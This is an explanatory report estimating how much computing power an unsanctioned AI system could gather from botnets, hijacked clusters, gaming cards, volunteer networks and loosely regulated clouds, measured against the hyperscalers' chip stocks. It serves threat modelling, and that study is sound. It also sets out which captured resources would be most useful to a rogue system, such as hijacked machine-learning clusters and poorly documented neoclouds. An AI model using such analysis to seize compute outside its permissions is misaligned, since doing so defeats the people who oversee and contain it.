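# Computing power outside sanctioned control: botnets, cryptojacking, consumer graphics cards and lightly regulated clouds

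## What does an AI system need from a computer, and how can very different machines be compared?

An unsanctioned AI system is one that runs without the permission of its developer, the hardware's owner or the law. Like any AI system, it needs processors for its arithmetic, memory for the numbers that make up the model, and electricity and network links that somebody pays for. Companies that build AI get these from data centers. An unsanctioned system would have to find them elsewhere, for instance in home computers, in hacked devices under one remote controller (a botnet), in machine-learning clusters that intruders have hijacked, or at cloud firms that rent out processors and ask few questions. For years, volunteers have lent idle machines to science and criminals have mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission (cryptojacking), so there is a record from which to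 estimate the size of some of these sources.

People trying to stop an unsanctioned AI system work under constraints that it can ignore. They need authority to enter a network, they answer to courts and customers, and they may test a tool for weeks before they trust it. But if most computing power stays with its lawful owners, these defenders can run more copies of comparable models on more problems, and may outmatch the system despite its freedom. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI chips, attributes most of the world's AI computing power to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle).

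However, the amount of computing power that companies own does not show how much they would use for defence. Epoch AI notes that the hyperscalers rent chips to customers, train their own models and run the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Only part of that capacity would ever go to finding or containing a hostile system. An unsanctioned system also does not need as much computing power as its opponents to survive or to do harm once. Comparing totals is most useful for a long contest, in which both sides keep developing new attacks and defences and the side with more computing power can do more of that work.

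### Operations, training and inference

The basic unit of the arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed.

An AI model of the kind that writes text consists mainly of weights, which are stored numbers, often many billions of them. Training makes the model by adjusting the weights over a vast body of examples. Inference is the running of the finished model, which produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two differ enormously in the work they require. Take Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. Each weight enters roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token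 of output costs about 140 billion FLOP. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to change each weight, and it covers trillions of tokens. For a run over 15 trillion tokens the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹ weights) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A single H100 would need about a century for this training run, even at its full rated speed, which it would never sustain. It could do the arithmetic for one token of output in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Training a large model within months therefore takes thousands of chips working closely together. Once the model is trained, separate machines can each run a copy with little traffic between them, if the model fits in each machine's memory.

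### Why memory often matters more than arithmetic

Whether a model fits on a machine depends on the machine's memory. Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, a benchmark suite for inference chips, puts Llama 3 70B at 140 gigabytes (GB) when each weight takes 16 bits. Storing the numbers with fewer bits, called quantization, reduces this to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, but loses some accuracy. On a graphics card, the weights should be in the card's own fast memory (VRAM), which must also hold the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far. Longer prompts and more simultaneous requests require even more memory, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*.

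Capacity alone does not settle the matter, because the chip must also read the weights. Each new token depends on the one before it, so a chip that serves a single user reads the whole set of weights, does about two operations with each, and then begins again for the next token. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Bandwidth here means how much data the chip can read from memory per second. Caballo Compute lists the Nvidia B200, a successor to the H100, with 192 GB of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Reading 70 GB at that rate takes almost 9 milliseconds, which limits output to about 114 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle about 99% of the time. Many recent large models use only part of their weights for any one token, which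 reduces the amount of data read but not the memory needed to store the model.

Data-center operators recover much of the idle time by batching, which means serving many requests with each pass over the weights. Each additional request needs its own key-value cache, so batching works best on chips with memory to spare. Baseten, a company that sells inference services, says arithmetic is instead the limit when processing the prompt before the first token appears and when generating images and video.

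Cheap storage cannot substitute for fast memory. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* describes a demonstration in which Kioxia and Nvidia put 144 flash drives behind a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The drives held about 82 times as much data as the rack's fast memory and delivered it at roughly 1/320 of the speed. One of these drives reads 12.5 GB per second. At that rate, a 70 GB model would produce one token every five and a half seconds. A home computer with a large disk can therefore store a model but run it too slowly to be useful.

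### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of different makes, analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (rated 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

The rated speed is the "dense" one, which excludes the gain some chips get from skipping zeros. Where a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, equals 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200 equals 2.53. The H100 is a convenient reference chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that a named chip is easier to picture than a count of operations and that the H100 had been the most widely used AI chip. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

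The same method works for a gaming card, as long as both chips' speeds are for numbers of the same length. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and Baseten's rule of thumb is that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), a hardware register independent of the manufacturer, lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with 32 GB of memory. Halving the H100's 8-bit rating gives a 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion, so the RTX 5090 is equivalent to 209.5 ÷ 989.5, or 0.21 H100e. Dividing the card's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.11, about half the correct figure.

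On paper, then, five of these cards slightly exceed one H100. They have 160 GB of memory in total but only 32 GB each, too little to hold the 70-billion-weight model even at 4 bits per weight. The smaller Llama 3 8B, which takes 16 GB at 16 bits, fits easily. Five cards in five homes could each run a copy of the small model, but to run the large one they would have to split it and pass intermediate results over the internet for every token.

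### Where the unit misleads

All rated speeds are optimistic. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes the analyst firm SemiAnalysis as saying that "peak numbers are almost never reached in real-world workloads". The percentage shortfall depends on memory, software and the links between chips, so comparing machines by their rated speeds can be misleading.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone gives a large distortion even between data-center chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to compare hardware "beyond FLOP/s". *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps and keeps a long record of them in memory. According to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT,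 *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the modelled request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this measure one Nvidia GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

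The index does not account for the maturity of software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the modelled throughput. Even so, a total in H100e probably overstates the capacity of scattered consumer machines for long agentic tasks, because the index gives more weight to large, fast memory and fast links between chips, and these machines have little of either.

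Old graphics cards fare worse because they lack the circuits that modern cards have for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit work on these circuits runs about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit work. Suppose an old card manages 10 trillion 32-bit operations per second and has 8 GB of memory. Two hundred such cards would equal one H100e on paper, but none of them could hold even Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. A count of graphics cards therefore means little without their age and memory, and valuing old cards at the speed of new ones would inflate the total many times over.

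H100e can understate the usefulness of ordinary processors, the general-purpose chips at the center of every computer. Their arithmetic is so slow by AI standards that they barely register in H100e, which is about right for training or for long prompts. But their main memory is often large, and it isn't always too slow to be useful. The rack in TechRadar's account also contains 36 general-purpose processors, which read their own memory at a combined 14 terabytes per second, or about 0.39 each. That is a twentieth of the bandwidth of each AI chip beside them, and enough in principle to generate five or six tokens per second from a 70 GB model. These are expensive server parts, and a desktop computer would be considerably slower. Even so, slow output from a capable model may be useful to an AI system when speed doesn't matter.

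The H100e is least useful as a measure of home routers and similar devices, which have often made up botnets. A million routers, each performing a billion operations per second with 256 megabytes of memory, would together provide 10¹⁵ operations per second, or half an H100e, and 256 terabytes of memory. But no single router could hold a useful language model, and a model split into thousands of fragments would spend nearly all its time waiting for data to cross home internet connections. The million routers would therefore have almost no practical value for running a large model, though they may be useful for sending traffic.

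### From a count of devices to usable computing power

A better estimate has to discount the raw count for each of these obstacles. The later estimates use this product:

**usable compute = number of devices × capture share × share online × share with enough memory × speed per device × efficiency of joint work**

The capture share is the fraction of a pool of machines that an unauthorized user can use. The share online is an average over time, so a home computer that runs six hours a day counts as a quarter of a machine. Speed per device is measured in H100e. The efficiency of joint work is the fraction of their combined separate speed that the machines keep when they work together. It can be close to 1 when each machine runs its own copy of a small model, and very low when thousands of machines train one model over home connections. The usable compute of a pool therefore depends on the task.

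How much memory is enough also depends on the model. A smaller or more heavily quantized model can run on more machines but is usually less capable.

The factors also depend on one another. Neglected machines may be the easiest to capture, but also the oldest, with the least memory. The share with enough memory should therefore be measured among machines that an intruder could capture and keep online, and the average speed among those that also have enough memory. Figures for all the world's computers would make the estimate too high if intruders mainly capture old machines, and too low if they seek out powerful ones.

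Because the terms multiply, moderate discounts shrink the product quickly, so four fractions of one half leave a sixteenth. Errors also multiply. If each of the four fractions could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, so such estimates can establish little more than an order of magnitude.

The formula also separates three ceilings. The highest is all the hardware that exists, calculated as the number of devices times their speed. No intruder can exceed it without new chips, and reaching it would mean that every owner lost every machine at once. The second is the most hardware that anyone has captured before, according to the histories of botnets and cryptojacking. This ceiling is based on observation, but it could change. Past intruders wanted cryptocurrency, passwords or attack traffic,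 and had little reason to collect machines with large graphics memories. A more skilled intruder with a different aim might take more machines, or better ones. The third ceiling, which matters most for an unsanctioned AI system, is the hardware that can do useful AI work together, and calculating it requires every term of the product. A botnet of record size can rank high on the second ceiling but contribute almost nothing to the third. A single hijacked machine-learning cluster, with a few hundred modern chips on fast links, could run a model that the whole botnet could not, even though it would barely change a count of hacked devices.

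## How much computing power do hyperscalers and other lawful owners hold?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An earlier total, dated January 8, 2026, was 15 million H100 equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Most of the difference comes from sales in late 2025. The January total used Nvidia's accounts up to October 2025, and the later one added the rest of that year, when designers sold the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in a single quarter.

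Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists November 24, 2026, as the date of the sales database's latest revision. About 12 million H100e had reached buyers by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth over the following year at 2.6-fold, which implies roughly 31 million by mid-2026. If the stock grew at a similar pace throughout 2026, it would reach roughly 50 million by the end of the year.

| Date | H100e sold to date | Basis |
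|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 7 million | calculated from a threefold rise during 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | about 12 million | Epoch AI |
| September 2025 | about 16 million | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | about 31 million | calculated from 2.6-fold growth in a year |
| End of 2026 | about 50 million | extrapolated at 2.5-fold growth per year |

The 20 million total is the firmer basis for comparison because data on ownership and use exist for the same date. The total in late 2026 is probably closer to 50 million, which makes that figure better for comparisons with hardware that an unsanctioned AI system might reach then. A pool of 200,000 H100e would be 1% of the first total and 0.4% of the second.

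### How the estimate works

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in revenue from data-center computing for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, and then divides each part by an average price. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates 791,000 H100 and H200 chips at about $25,000 each, with a 90% probability that the true number is between 676,000 and 930,000.

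The evidence is weaker for other designers. Google does not sell most of its TPU AI chips, so the estimate relies on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon's Trainium chips, the large data centers known to use them give a reliable minimum, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. According to Epoch AI, most uncertainty intervals for individual chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

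A sold chip may also take months to come into use. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. About 16 million H100e would have been in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay were one quarter, and 12 million if it were two. The database never subtracts retired chips, but this matters less while the stock grows so quickly, with two-thirds of the end-2025 total less than a year old.

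The largest omission is consumer hardware, including every gaming card, because the database covers only dedicated AI accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Consumer computing power therefore has to be added to the database's total rather than treated as a share of it. If private owners held 10 million H100e in gaming cards, a hypothetical number, that would equal half the 2025 data-center stock but a third of the two combined.

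### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta had about 2.3 million.

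Companies seldom disclose how many chips they buy. Nvidia says its largest cloud and data-center customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center sales at about 11%. Epoch AI estimates about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was probably driving that spending up.

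The hyperscalers' 71% is well above their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design for themselves. The percentage is probably more reliable than the total of 20 million, since an error in the figure for Nvidia's sales would shift the estimates of both the hyperscalers' holdings and the world's in the same direction. The share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from other customers, and Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside firms such as Anthropic.

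The remaining 29% amounted to nearly 6 million H100e. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX as SpaceXAI, had about 550,000 in its two main data centers. That leaves about a fifth of the world's stock, or roughly 4 million H100e, for which no full breakdown exists. Neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies specializing in AI, probably own most of it. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity, according to Epoch AI. If some of the lawful stock is easier for an unsanctioned system to rent or break into, it may well be in this fifth, which has many owners and poor public data.

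The Chinese total excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. The older A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e, so 100,000 chips would equal between 32,000 and 100,000 H100s, at most 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Customs records point to a trade of similar size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Because Nvidia sold the smuggled chips to somebody, they are presumably still counted in the world total, but under the wrong owner.

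### Who uses them

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that decides what it does. When OpenAI runs a model on chips rented from Microsoft, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the chips as Microsoft's. A separate database, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counts them under OpenAI. Adding the two sets of figures would count the same hardware twice.

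The table gives the estimates for the five leading developers in December 2025. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100e that were probably in operation, without accounting for the uncertainty in that number.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% (8–14%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% (6–16%) |
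| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% (5–11%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% (4–10%) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% (3–4%) |

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported because the company has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies do not say how they divide their chips. Google says only that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for businesses.

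The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating stock. If only 12 million H100e were running, the share would be about half. The rest of the world's capacity runs advertising and recommendation systems, models from smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Some of it also serves the leading developers' models indirectly. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, and including the chips it uses for this might raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter.

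The organizations best able to study and counter an unsanctioned AI system therefore probably controlled less than half of all lawfully held computing power. But even one percent of OpenAI's capacity was about 17,000 H100e, equal in rated speed to more than 80,000 of the RTX 5090 gaming cards described earlier.

The developers' share is probably rising. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years. Spending data for 2026 roughly match this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold.

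### The largest single sites

For training, the size of the largest sites matters as well as the world total. In late November 2026, the largest by computing power was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, next with 1.02 million, followed by Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana with 818,000, which Anthropic uses. Matching the rated speed of Colossus 2 would take more than five million RTX 5090s.

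New Carlisle is the largest by electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2, because its Amazon chips are rated for less computation per watt. Each site holds around 2% or 3% of the world's computing power in 2026.

These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Where the chips are unknown, analysts may infer a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an 80% chance that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some revisions are large. A table published with Cottier's *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (2026) listed Meta's Prometheus site at about 760,000 H100e in May 2026. In late November, Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, even though the fifth had only 637,000 H100e,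 so the earlier estimate was apparently too high.

The 96 data centers in the database typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A fair comparison should therefore discount lawful computing power for downtime, though by much less than it discounts home computers that their owners switch off. Data center owners could also use some of the idle capacity in an emergency.

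### How fast the total is growing

The stock of AI computing power grew about 3.3-fold per year from 2022, according to the January 2026 edition of the sales data, and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Growth in quarterly sales also slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which means that sales double every nine months. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

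Computing power at the largest site has grown faster than the world total, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, though construction delays could push that date back.

Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion per year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it already took up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. If spending stayed flat, total computing power could still grow for years because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but it would grow more slowly.

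If growth does continue at 2.5-fold per year, any outside pool of fixed size loses 60% of its relative weight annually:

share after *t* years = initial share × 2.5⁻ᵗ

An outside pool of 1 million H100e would equal 5% of the lawful stock at the end of 2025, 2% a year later and 0.8% at the end of 2027. To keep its share, the pool would have to grow as fast as the data centers do, either by capturing more machines or because the owners of its existing machines bought new hardware. Even if its share shrank, the pool could still run as many copies of a given model as before.

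## How much computing power have volunteers pooled, from SETI@home to Folding@home?

Volunteer computing uses privately owned devices for scientific calculation, with the owners' consent. It shows what a scattered network can deliver under favorable conditions, since the owners install the software themselves and pay for the electricity, and nobody is trying to shut the network down. The largest such network, Folding@home, had more than a million devices in spring 2020, and news reports put its speed at about 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second). For AI work, however, it was probably worth only 500 to 1,500 H100s, or roughly a thousandth of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

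### How a server divides the work

Most volunteer projects use BOINC, an open-source platform from the University of California, Berkeley. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes how it works. A research group runs a server with a long list of jobs. A volunteer's computer contacts the server, downloads a job and its input files, does the calculation in the background, uploads the result and then asks for more work.

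The research group cannot assume that the results are correct, because home computers make errors and some volunteers cheat. The server therefore usually gives each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the results if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. This at least halves the network's useful capacity, so BOINC can also track which machines are reliable and check those only occasionally. Valid results can also disagree, because different chips round numbers differently and these tiny differences grow in a physical simulation. For such work, BOINC can restrict the copies of a job to machines of the same type.

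Each job also has a deadline, often a few weeks away. If a computer misses it, the server creates a new copy for another machine. Job sizes vary too, because a calculation that takes five minutes on a fast desktop could take a week on a phone. SETI@home needed 86 versions of its programs to cover the different machines.

### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home, which sent work to volunteers from 1999 to 2020, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial technology. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, explain that the project split its recordings into 256 narrow frequency bands and cut each band into 107-second segments. Each segment holds about a million four-bit samples, or half a megabyte. The analysis covered 123,000 rates at which a transmitter's motion might shift a signal's frequency, so a small download kept a home computer busy for a long time.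 The search was limited to a fairly narrow range of frequencies because the recordings had to be stored and sent over home connections.

According to *HEP@Home*, SETI@home ran on about a million computers in the mid-2000s and reached 60 teraFLOPS, five times the speed of a large supercomputer. Korpela and colleagues report about 1 petaFLOPS from more than 100,000 computers. If both counts are roughly right, about a tenth as many machines did some 17 times as much work, presumably because home computers had become much faster.

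SETI@home moved to the volunteer computing platform BOINC in 2005. By the end of 2018, according to Anderson, about 700,000 devices were active in some 30 projects. They had 4 million processor cores and 560,000 graphics processors, and together averaged 93 petaFLOPS. That figure may be too high, since three of the best-known projects, including SETI@home, averaged only about 1 petaFLOPS each. Even so, it amounts to only about 0.13 teraFLOPS per device, while a new computer had a peak speed of over 3 teraFLOPS. The average is lower because volunteers switch their machines off, many machines are older, and scientific programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed.

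Anderson also estimated how large volunteer computing could become. More than 2 billion consumer PCs, at 3 teraFLOPS each, would have a combined peak of 6,000 exaFLOPS. Studies suggested that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that a desktop computer is available about 60% of the time. Multiplying these numbers gives 180 to 360 exaFLOPS, about 2,000 to 4,000 times what the projects had. Low participation explains most of the gap. The 700,000 active devices, even if all of them were PCs, equaled only 0.035% of the 2 billion. That percentage would be the capture share for a volunteer network in the formula for usable compute.

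Lifetime totals overstate current participation because they count every device that ever took part, including those scrapped long ago. World Community Grid's *By project* (2026) lists 7.7 million devices for this one BOINC project, 11 times the number active in all volunteer projects in 2018.

### Folding@home in spring 2020

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold and move, began in October 2000 as a screen saver. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009) reports that more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time in about 12 months, equivalent to 10,000 processors running continuously. The project later added software for graphics cards and PlayStation 3 consoles. In September 2007 it passed 1 petaFLOPS, when the fastest supercomputer had 0.28 petaFLOPS.

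At the start of 2020, Folding@home had about 30,000 devices. Then it turned to the virus that causes COVID-19 and asked the public for help. Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* says that over 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the total passed a million in under three months. They think many people welcomed something useful to do when they felt helpless.

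The published speeds for that spring differ by more than a factor of two because they are based on different ways of counting both operations and machines.

| Figure | Machines counted | Native exaFLOPS | x86-equivalent exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, March 25 | 436,000 graphics processors and 4.6 million cores, active within 50 days | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Website, mid-April | not given in news reports | about 1.2 (calculated) | 2.43 |
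| Project's later estimate of its peak | 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million cores, active within three days | about 0.53 (calculated) | 1.01 |

The native count is the number of operations the hardware performs. The x86-equivalent count estimates how many operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same calculation. Folding@home's *FLOPS* gives the example of an exponential, which counts as one operation on a graphics processor and 20 on a PC. Such functions make up only about a tenth of the instructions, so the overall difference is about twofold. Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) reproduces the website's statistics for March 25, which show the same ratio. In April, volunteers on the project's forum pointed out that the headline used the larger count. One of them, in *New Stats Update 4/8/20* (2020), gave the native speed as 1.18 exaFLOPS, and a post in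 *Over 2 exaflops!* made the same correction.

This does not explain the gap between 2.43 and 1.01 exaFLOPS, however, because both are x86-equivalent. The likely cause is the period over which the project counted machines. Zimmerman and colleagues assumed 3.53 teraFLOPS per graphics processor and 0.0127 per processor core, which for the machines they counted gives:

(280,000 × 3.53) + (4,800,000 × 0.0127) ≈ 1.05 million teraFLOPS, or 1.05 exaFLOPS

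The website's figures for March imply almost the same speed per card. At that speed, a total of 2.43 exaFLOPS would require about 670,000 graphics processors, 2.4 times as many as the project counted in three days at its peak. The website's total apparently included several hundred thousand cards whose owners had stopped taking part or ran the software only occasionally.

The three-day count is therefore the better measure of what the network could do at one time. It may still be too high, because a card that worked for only an hour counts in full. But the assumed speed per card is low. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach three times that speed, and many volunteers had newer cards.

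Some of the growth in March may also have come from a change in the statistics. According to a forum post, *F@H OS Stats*, the statistics page changed its format overnight and the reported speed rose from 47 to 474 petaFLOPS. The post gives no clear date, but the new speed is close to the 470 petaFLOPS that Folding@home announced on March 20 (Hill, *Folding@home Tops World's Fastest Supercomputer With 2.4 ExaFLOPS For COVID-19 Research*). The average number of cores per processor rose from three to almost eight the same night, which new volunteers alone are unlikely to have caused.

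### How many H100s was the network worth?

The answer depends heavily on numerical precision. An H100's rating is 1,979 teraFLOPS at 8 bits and half that at 16 bits, but only 67 teraFLOPS for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which does not use its AI circuits. Dividing Folding@home's speed by each rating gives these numbers of H100s:

| Precision of the H100's rating | Headline, x86-equivalent (2.43 exaFLOPS) | Headline, native (1.2 exaFLOPS) | Three-day count, native (0.53 exaFLOPS) |
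|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 600 | 270 |
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 1,200 | 540 |
| 32-bit | 36,000 | 18,000 | 7,900 |

The x86-equivalent column is misleading at every precision. An H100 also calculates exponentials far more efficiently than a PC processor does, so the same adjustment would roughly double its rating. A fair comparison uses native operations on both sides.

Protein simulations rely mainly on 32-bit arithmetic, so the 32-bit row is the right comparison. On that basis, the network then matched about 8,000 H100s by the three-day count, or about 21,000 if the average card was as fast as a GTX 980.

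The 16-bit row is the fairest comparison for AI work and follows Epoch AI's rule for chips without an 8-bit mode. Most gaming cards of the time lacked AI circuits, so storing a model in 16 bits would have saved memory without making the arithmetic much faster. The total in this row is 540 H100s by the three-day count, or about 1,400 if the average card matched a GTX 980. Some volunteers had cards from 2018 or later with AI circuits, which would raise the total, but the statistics do not show how many did.

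The comparison with Summit, the fastest supercomputer of the time, has the same problem. Folding@home claimed a fivefold lead by comparing its 1.01 exaFLOPS with Summit's peak of 0.2. But Summit's figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic used in supercomputer rankings, which is much slower than arithmetic on shorter numbers. Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral* reports that Summit had already reached 3.3 exaFLOPS on AI tasks with shorter numbers. NVIDIA gives a lower figure, 0.445 exaFLOPS, on HPL-AI, a standard test that also allows shorter numbers. For AI work, Summit's 27,648 graphics processors, which had fast links to one another, were therefore either roughly level with the volunteers' 280,000 or several times faster.

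Arithmetic speed still overstates what the home machines could do, because most of them had little graphics memory. A GTX 980 has 4 GB, too little to run Llama 3 8B even at 4 bits per weight, because the card must also store the conversation. If 280,000 volunteers each had an RTX 5090 instead, together they would have nearly 60,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. But the RTX 5090 is expensive, and a random group of home users would own far fewer of them.

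### Servers and the decline after the peak

Folding@home gained volunteers faster than it could supply them with work. Merritt reports that its researchers briefly scrambled for more servers. TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* reports that by mid-April data was arriving at about 6 terabytes per hour, and staff had to spend time clearing server space instead of setting up new simulations. At that rate the project would have received a petabyte in a week, as much as SETI@home's entire archive of raw data from its main telescope. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies helped expand the servers.

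The strain fell on the few research groups that had to prepare the jobs and store all the results. The volunteers' connections could handle their share, since 6 terabytes per hour spread over 280,000 graphics cards is about 21 megabytes per card an hour, which a home connection can upload in seconds or minutes. Any network organized this way needs a center to distribute jobs and collect results, and cannot keep running without it.

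Most of the added capacity did not last. On October 31, 2025, Folding@home had 12.9 native petaFLOPS, or 24.8 x86-equivalent, about 1% of the headline figure from April 2020. The native figure equals the 16-bit throughput of 13 H100s. If the project still assumes the speed of an old card for every graphics processor, the true figure could be several times higher, but still tiny compared with any modern AI data center. Rosetta@home, a protein project that uses BOINC, also shrank, from about 55,000 active computers and 0.49 petaFLOPS in September 2020 to 23,000 computers and 0.07 petaFLOPS in a more recent count.

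The peak probably depended on conditions early in the pandemic, when many people were at home and wanted to help. It is good evidence that a million machines can join a network within weeks, but not that they will stay. An intruder does not need to keep the machines' owners interested, but will still lose machines when they are switched off, repaired or replaced.

### Why simulations are easier to spread than a language model

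Folding@home's method suits scattered machines because researchers can learn how a protein moves from many separate simulations, and no machine has to wait for another's result while it calculates. A home computer receives a starting position for the atoms, calculates how they move over a very short time and returns the result. Zimmerman and colleagues say that machines contact the server only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days. Researchers then combine the results statistically into a map of the shapes the protein can take.

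Some of the work, though, had to be done in sequence. To find good starting positions for the virus's spike protein, the researchers ran 22 simulations at a time and used the results to choose the next 22. A slow machine would have delayed every later round, so they ran this part on Microsoft's cloud. They gave volunteers the many simulations that followed, which could run in any order.

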